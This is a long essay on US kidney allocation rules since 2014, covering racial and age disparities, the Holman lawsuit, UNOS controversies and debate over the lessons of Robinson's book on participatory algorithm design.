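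Some of the early jump was bound to be temporary. When the rules changed, patients with many years of previously uncounted dialysis moved to the front of the queue all at once, and their share of transplants would fall once they had received kidneys. SRTR's analysts call this a bolus effect. The *OPTN/SRTR 2015 Annual Data Report* looked for it in quarterly figures and found that larger shares of transplants went to Black and Hispanic candidates, younger candidates, those with many antibodies and those with at least five years on dialysis. Candidates with blood type B gained only slightly.

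UNOS announced in *Odds for receiving a kidney transplant now equal for black, white and Hispanic candidates* that the imbalance had "now disappeared". But the 2014 rules may deserve less credit for this. Scientific American's *Racial Gap in Kidney Transplants Combated by Policy Changes* reports an analysis of almost 200,000 patients that found the gap between Black and white candidates had already closed in 2010, after the earlier cuts to tissue matching.

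Later studies found large racial and ethnic gaps in kidney transplant rates. The review *Structural Barriers Underlying Kidney and Liver Transplant Inequity in Hispanic Americans* cites an analysis of 290,763 candidates from 2015 to 2023. After adjustment for other differences, Latino candidates received kidneys from deceased donors at a rate 27% lower than white candidates did. In *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum of transplant care*, 76% of white candidates received a transplant within five years of joining the waiting list, compared with 58% of Black and Hispanic candidates. That study includes kidneys from living donors, which the allocation rules don't control, so its figures are weaker evidence of the rules' effects.

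These results are hard to reconcile with UNOS's announcement, although adjusted and unadjusted rates can differ a lot. The safest conclusion is that the new rules narrowed the gap at first and that equal access, if it ever existed, did not last.

The rules also do not help patients who never join the waiting list. *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis in the United States* followed 439,455 adults who started dialysis between 2015 and 2019. About a fifth of both Black and white patients joined the list, but after adjustment for age, health and other factors, Black patients were 14% less likely than white patients to join.

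### Age, longevity and survival

Under the new system, a larger share of kidneys went to younger people. In the samples in *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*, the share of recipients aged 18 to 45 rose from 25% to 32%, while the share aged 56 and over fell from 51% to 45%. Israni and colleagues had predicted a shift of this kind. Robinson says that the final rules did not profoundly alter anyone's chance of a kidney by age, which seems to understate the change a little.

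Longevity matching worked roughly as designed. Aeder, Turgeon and colleagues (2016) found in *Where Are the KDPI 0-20% Kidneys Going in the New KAS?* that the share of the best kidneys going to the top EPTS group nearly doubled, although patients who needed several organs received 22.5% of those kidneys. The top EPTS group also waited nearly 400 days less than other kidney-only recipients, according to *Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation in the United States*.

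*Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy* finds that the survival of transplanted kidneys improved after 2014 and again after the next major change in 2021. Medical care also improved over those years, so comparing the periods can't show whether the rules made transplants last longer. However, the share of recipients who needed dialysis soon after the operation, because the new kidney was slow to start working, rose from about 26% before the 2014 change to 31% after it and 35% after the 2021 change, according to *Delayed graft function and long-term outcomes after deceased donor kidney transplantation*. The study suggests that longer journeys and greater use of donors whose hearts had stopped caused the increase.

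### The Holman lawsuit and the end of the local zones

The 2014 rules kept the donation service areas, even though a patient's chance of getting a kidney could be many times higher in one area than in another. OPTN's 2012 proposal listed variation by location among the main faults of the old rules, but the committee did not propose new zones. Robinson's claim that the documents from the debate scarcely mention geography is therefore too strong.

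A lawsuit about lungs forced OPTN to reconsider its use of geographic zones. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old in a Manhattan hospital who urgently needed a lung transplant, sued the Department of Health and Human Services. Lungs went first to candidates in the donor's zone, so lungs from a donor in New Jersey, just across the river from Holman, could go to a New Jersey patient who was less sick than she was. A federal court in New York ordered the department to begin an emergency review, and the department passed the question to OPTN. Within a week of the lawsuit, OPTN's executive committee replaced the lung zones with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital.

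In Robinson's account, a court resolved in a few days what the long public process had left alone. Strictly, the court ordered a review and OPTN wrote the new rule, but OPTN had little room to keep the zones. Federal regulations prohibit basing allocation on where a candidate lives, except where other goals such as avoiding waste require it, and the zones' boundaries had no medical basis.

The same argument applied to kidneys, and in December 2019 OPTN's board voted to replace the kidney zones and regions with a 250-nautical-mile circle. The change took effect in March 2021.

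### Changes up to 2026

OPTN has since removed race from two calculations. One was the estimate of kidney function used to determine when a patient can start earning waiting time before dialysis. Common formulas raised this estimate by 16% or more for Black patients. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was given about 21, which was above the threshold of 20, and could not yet earn waiting time. OPTN banned these formulas in 2022, and in 2023 it began requiring hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost.

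The other calculation, the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), originally raised a kidney's estimated risk of failure by about 20% if the donor was Black, a larger penalty than for diabetes or high blood pressure. On 31 October 2024 OPTN removed race from the formula, along with hepatitis C, which drugs can now cure. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the years before and after the change. Black donors' share of kidneys in the best band rose from 6.9% to 16.9%. The share of Black donors' kidneys that hospitals transplanted rose from 66.9% to 71.5%, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%.

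Within most bands, however, hospitals used a smaller share of Black donors' kidneys than before. He and colleagues suggest that surgeons may still be judging these kidneys by the old standard. A simpler possible explanation is that many of the kidneys that moved up a band were probably weaker on the other measures than those already there, which would lower the average even if surgeons ignored race.

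A more basic problem is that organisations often skip the ranking. When staff fear that an organ will go to waste, they may offer it to a hospital likely to accept it quickly, bypassing candidates higher on the list. About one in 45 transplanted organs was allocated out of sequence in 2018, and nearly one in five was by 2024. For kidneys, He and colleagues found that the rate fell from 20.2% to 16.8% in the year after the KDPI change. The new score may not be the cause, because federal officials and OPTN also acted against the practice in August 2025. Among the lowest-quality kidneys, the rate stayed at about 30%.

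OPTN also plans to replace the bands with a single continuous score, in which medical factors, waiting time and distance would all add points and no candidate would lose priority by falling just outside a band. It made this change for lungs in March 2023. The change for kidneys has taken longer, and the four bands from 2014 were still in use in October 2025, when the data in He and colleagues' study end.

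UNOS no longer runs the OPTN alone. A September 2023 federal law allowed the government to divide the work among several contractors. In 2024 the health department hired the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit, to support an OPTN board separate from UNOS's own. UNOS kept part of the work, and a 2026 study by He and colleagues still lists it as the keeper of the network's research data.

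## The lessons Robinson drew and how readers received them

In December 2022, three months after the book came out, Robinson used an online panel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Book Talk* (2022), to draw six lessons from the kidney case for people who govern other software. Readers have mostly praised the book. Their doubts are about who took part in the redesign, how much influence the participants had, and what happened to the rules once programmers and hospitals began using them.

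### The six lessons

Robinson thinks an algorithm draws people's attention to the moral choices inside it and away from the ones around it. The kidney committee could shift the balance between utility and equity by changing a few numbers in a formula, and people argued about that balance for a decade. Robinson thinks they neglected geography (though OPTN's documents discuss it more than he suggests) and the question of how patients get onto the waiting list. As he told the Russell Sage Foundation, part of the problem is that federal authorities grade transplant centres on their results and can shut down the weak ones, so a centre has a reason to turn away a patient who has nobody at home to help or no way of getting to checkups. At a surgeons' meeting he heard one say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world". A fairer ranking doesn't help patients whom no centre will list. He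 compares this with Virginia Eubanks's study of Los Angeles, where an algorithm for assigning shelter beds to homeless people caused great excitement although the city's real problem was a shortage of beds.

Robinson at first thought of public opinion as a raw material, like coal, that somebody had to dig up. He came to believe that taking part forms people's opinions, because the participants in the kidney debate gradually influenced one another's ideas of fairness. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. OPTN's documents show that the proposals changed, which can happen without anyone changing their mind. Robinson also says many of the experts are still angry that the final rules did not maximise total benefit.

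Earlier in his career, Robinson argued that more people would take part in policymaking if governments published the underlying data. He now thinks most people also need someone to turn the data into plain summaries and charts, as SRTR did for the Dallas forum. That work costs money, and whoever does it gains power over the debate. UNOS, for instance, built a score that compares how much a patient's chance of a transplant depends on things that should not matter, such as race, gender and location. Robinson calls this a "very loaded" thing to do, but says people are not equipped to have the conversation if nobody does it. He favors funding one central analysis and also releasing the data, so that critics can check the analysis. In the kidney debate, academics challenged the modellers on some points.

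Deliberation also burdens the people invited to take part. Patients have to travel, give up time and think through a difficult subject, and this is hardest for those with the least money. Robinson does not think the transplant system did particularly well at easing this burden. His better example is participatory budgeting in Brazil, where residents help decide how to spend public money and some organisers have paid for childcare and food at evening meetings.

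Robinson calls numbers a moral anaesthetic. If Alice gets a kidney because she has more points than Bob, the decision looks like arithmetic, and nobody has to dwell on the fact that Bob goes without. Scholars of science and technology usually object to this because it hides a cruel choice. Robinson agrees up to a point, but he argues that someone has to choose even when no choice is good, and that a number can help them carry on. He says patients want a surgeon who concentrates on the operation, not necessarily one who feels their pain. The two views are compatible if people argue openly about the formula and then let it settle individual cases, which is roughly what happened with kidneys.

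Robinson's sixth lesson is that knowledge and participation don't always bring power. He learned it late in his research, when someone mentioned Miriam Holman's lawsuit over lungs, which spoiled the "tidy participatory victory" he thought he had found. Robinson believes the local zones should have been removed, but he is uneasy about how it happened. A prominent law firm took the case for free, through a family friend, and gave the judge what Robinson calls a 300-page crash course in transplantation, which few patients could have arranged.

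Internal UNOS emails suggest that pressure came from within UNOS as well as from the court. According to The Markup's *In Emails, Contractor Tries To Orchestrate New Federal Transplant Policy* (2024), UNOS board member Alexandra Glazier wrote to a health department lawyer in November 2017, before Holman sued. She asked the department to order a change for lungs, which she said would send "an important and powerful signal about a more controversial topic", meaning livers. The judge declined to order wider sharing of lungs and instead ordered a review that the department's own lawyer had volunteered. After liver patients brought a similar suit the following year, OPTN rewrote the liver rules too. The Markup and The Washington Post found that patients in several poorer, more rural states lost out, while those in states such as New York and California gained.

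Glazier replied that board members are expected to give their opinions on policy and that the plaintiffs had cherry-picked the documents. The UNOS board said it found no improper motives or influence. Even so, the emails make Robinson's lesson harsher, because he contrasts a slow public process with a fast court, and here an insider also used the threat of a lawsuit to get around the public process.

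### Who took part, and whether it mattered

Robinson does not present OPTN's outreach as a model. The meetings were open to everyone, but attendance depended on luck, on whom people knew and on whether they could fly to a hotel in another city. Clive Grawe heard about the Dallas forum through a group for people with polycystic kidney disease. Another patient got involved because his kidney specialist sat on the policy committee. Both men already had connections to specialists or organised patients. Someone who had spent years on dialysis without a referral to a transplant centre, the kind of patient who fared worst under the old rules, would have been much less likely to hear about a meeting.

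A more serious doubt arose from UNOS executives' emails, which a Senate investigation made public. Robinson told the panel about one in which the chief executive compared public participation to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall. Robinson took this to mean that participation is a performance with no real effect on the result. He did not name the chief executive, but it was probably Brian Shepard, who ran UNOS from 2012 until late 2022.

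Shepard described the process very differently in public. At an August 2022 Senate Finance Committee hearing, transcribed in *A System in Need of Repair* (2024), he said that UNOS brought together professionals and patients with strongly held opinions and used those opinions to improve the system. OPTN's own patient committee submitted a letter to the same hearing urging immediate reforms. The following year, the patient committee's vice-chair, McCarthy, who had waited six years for her most recent transplant, told senators that she had no confidence in getting a safe and fair system while UNOS had any role in it.

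Robinson said the email troubled him deeply but did not describe the case he had studied. His test compares what the experts planned before outsiders became involved with what they eventually adopted. Here, the experts wanted to maximise life years and got something "profoundly different".

In SRTR's simulations, the adopted rules gained only about a third as many life years as LYFT, but comparing before and after cannot show what caused the change. Hospitals' worries about complexity helped to end LYFT, and legal advice ended age matching. When commenters raised concerns about older patients' access in 2012, the committee left the survival score unchanged. Patients' objections seem to have mattered most at the start, in Dallas, before the committee had settled on a design. The email could therefore be wrong about 2007 and closer to the truth about 2012.

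### Who speaks for patients, and in whose terms

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley who was on the panel, worried about tokenism. She cited an article by Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss, *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and said that designers can easily treat one patient as a representative of all patients. She also pointed out that each new viewpoint makes a problem more complicated and can cause serious delays. The kidney redesign took a decade, and throughout it patients who reached the waiting list late got no credit for their earlier years on dialysis.

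Le Clainche-Piel (2024) makes a sharper complaint about representation in *Aux algorithmes, citoyens !*, a review for the French site La Vie des idées. Robinson borrows the disability movement's slogan "Nothing about us without us", but Le Clainche-Piel suggests that "nothing for them without them" would fit better, because only a few representatives whom the institutions recognised took part. Le Clainche-Piel adds that this kind of participation also helps the AI industry, in which Robinson now works, win public acceptance for its products. Robinson's account of how patients came to the meetings answers part of this criticism. Grawe came through a patient group and opposed the plan under discussion, but the committee still decided what to do with his objection.

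Raji preferred to give people more power once a system is running. She said researchers on hiring software have moved from asking whom to consult on the design towards giving outside auditors access and letting people challenge decisions. She thought people should at least know that an algorithm made the decision. She cited Grawe as someone who could see a rule and object to it, though she remembered his complaint as being about the use of race when it was about age. She also thought patients might be better at describing how a rule harms them than at choosing its variables.

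Kidney allocation already had the audits, since SRTR publishes figures on it every year, but individual challenges were harder. Nathan Matias, a Cornell professor also on the panel, offered Holman's lawsuit as an example of affected people changing a system after its design, but such a lawsuit required lawyers willing to work for free. Robinson answered that people can start participating without being invited. Disabled people shaped the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 because they were determined to, regardless of what Congress had intended.

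He also asked supporters of participation, some of whom expect the public to agree with them, what happens if it doesn't. An opponent of pretrial detention, for example, may want affected communities to have a say because they expect them to vote to abolish it. Surveys that Robinson cites in the book found that the public would give former alcoholics lower priority for livers, even if those patients would do better after a transplant. Someone who rejects that result has to admit that they value certain outcomes more than the process.

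Matias was more interested in who sets the terms of the debate. Robinson had opened his talk with a picture of utility and equity on a scale, which Matias called "incredibly loaded". Definitions like these can give people a shared way to talk, but can also silence some of them. The kidney case supports him, because equity there meant fair chances for candidates, which left out patients whom no hospital had listed.

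Robinson replied that someone has to frame the analysis. He called the analysts' material incentives vital, but he also wants them to feel a duty to be fair and to try not to prejudge the answer. He saw this modesty in the data scientists who told the committee that a seemingly technical decision was a moral one. Modesty is a weak safeguard on its own, because good analysts have opinions too, and some of those behind SRTR's simulations published theirs in 2011. Publishing the data, which Robinson also wants, is a stronger safeguard.

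Matias also asked whether the people who organised the meetings and helped participants understand one another were the hidden experts in the story. Robinson strongly agreed. The records he used contain little about this work, and he said he would have pushed harder to find out about it had he known what book he was writing. Anyone who wants to copy the process is therefore missing much of the information on how to run it.

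### Numbers, code and what hospitals do

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, missed the panel but sent comments through the moderator. He thought much of machine learning's appeal comes from the attempt to take politics out of policymaking. Raji agreed that officials can blame an algorithm for decisions that are still theirs. She added that a formula cannot make an exception for an unusual case, such as a little girl who urgently needs an organ.

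Matias described what can happen when help depends on sympathy instead. He cited a study by Mark Igra and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of US COVID campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe raised nothing, while 1% of campaigns received a quarter of the money. These findings support Robinson's partial defence of numbers well. Making exceptions for patients whose stories move people would leave fewer organs for everyone else.

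Le Clainche-Piel finds two blind spots in the book. One is the interest that companies and professionals have in keeping control of these systems. No company sold the kidney rules for profit, which makes such interests seem less important here than in most cases. But UNOS did have a contract to protect. It was the only bidder in 1986 and, as the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee told the 2022 hearing, it won all seven later rounds.

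The book also overlooks what happens after the committee votes. Robinson never watches programmers turn the policy into code or doctors use the result, and he assumes that the agreed rules survive both steps. SRTR's audits partly make up for this by counting who actually receives kidneys. But the criticism has become stronger since the book came out, because by 2024 organ procurement organisations were skipping the ranking far more often, and in those cases the order that the public argued over does not decide who gets the transplant.

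### Praise, and how settled the problem is

A 2022 review on the blog DemocracySpot praises Robinson's book for showing the benefits of centralized decisions. The reviewer thinks local control of organ allocation would probably have worked less well, although supporters of participation usually prefer local decisions. The history of the local zones supports the reviewer's view, because they made a patient's chances depend heavily on address. But a national body kept those zones for decades, and the liver case shows that one national decision can hurt several states at once.

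The economist Alvin Roth, who shared a Nobel prize for work on matching markets, quoted a Slate excerpt from the book at length in his blog post *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics*. He called it "upbeat" but gave little opinion of his own. In *Participatory Engineering of Algorithmic Social Technologies*, an extended review for Harvard Data Science Review, Venkatachalapathy (2025) calls the book important and takes from it the need for participatory organisations that can adapt. Kidney allocation has a standing committee that can revisit its rules, and OPTN has changed them several times since 2014. None of these readers represents the transplant doctors who, by Robinson's account, are still angry about the outcome.

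The publisher's page for Robinson's book also carries promotional endorsements, including one from Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. She includes kidney transplant lists among algorithms that "have been largely resolved". Robinson's own description fits the record much better. He told the Russell Sage Foundation that success in a democracy is a "hot mess" that people can tolerate until they come back and improve it. He also named defects that no ranking could fix. At the time, for example, Medicare paid for most recipients' anti-rejection drugs for only three years, so some people lost their kidneys because they could not afford the medicine and then rejoined the list.

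### Whether the case transfers to other software

Robinson thinks the experience of redesigning kidney allocation applies at least partly to other fields. In a talk at Oxford, he presented it as a source of concrete lessons for democratizing the design of AI systems, and the Slate excerpt mentions courtrooms, hiring and housing.

Kidney allocation has unusual advantages, though. A donated organ is legally and ethically a gift that nobody may sell. No owner can claim the right to choose the recipient, whereas an employer regards a job as its own to give. The system also depends on the public's willingness to keep donating. Raji pointed out that an applicant or tenant may not know that software helped reject them. Transplant candidates know that a ranking exists, and some already belong to patient groups that can send someone to a meeting.

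Robinson also argues that participation costs less per decision when a single national body sets the rules, because the cost of forecasts, meetings and audits is spread over many decisions. This is a good argument for national rules, but it is also a reason not to copy the whole process for a tool that one county court uses. A vendor that sells the same hiring program to hundreds of employers could afford the process, but it has no duty like OPTN's to seek public comment.

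The purpose of the system also matters. Everyone in the kidney debate wanted more patients to get transplants, but they disagreed about who should get them first. In pretrial detention, where software estimates how dangerous a defendant is, some of the people affected want to abolish pretrial detention itself. A meeting about how to weight the score would leave out their main objection, which is the problem with attention that Robinson himself describes.

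The closest parallels to kidney allocation are probably other scarce things that public agencies hand out, such as school places, shelter beds and subsidised housing. Without waiting for a decade of meetings, an agency could publish forecasts of who would gain and lose under each rule, and hire a separate body to check the results. Legislatures could require the same of private companies. The checks would still depend on the quality of the records. Child welfare agencies, for example, rely on data about families that they have investigated before or that use public services. Wealthier families with the same problems are less likely to appear in that data, so an audit using it would miss them too.
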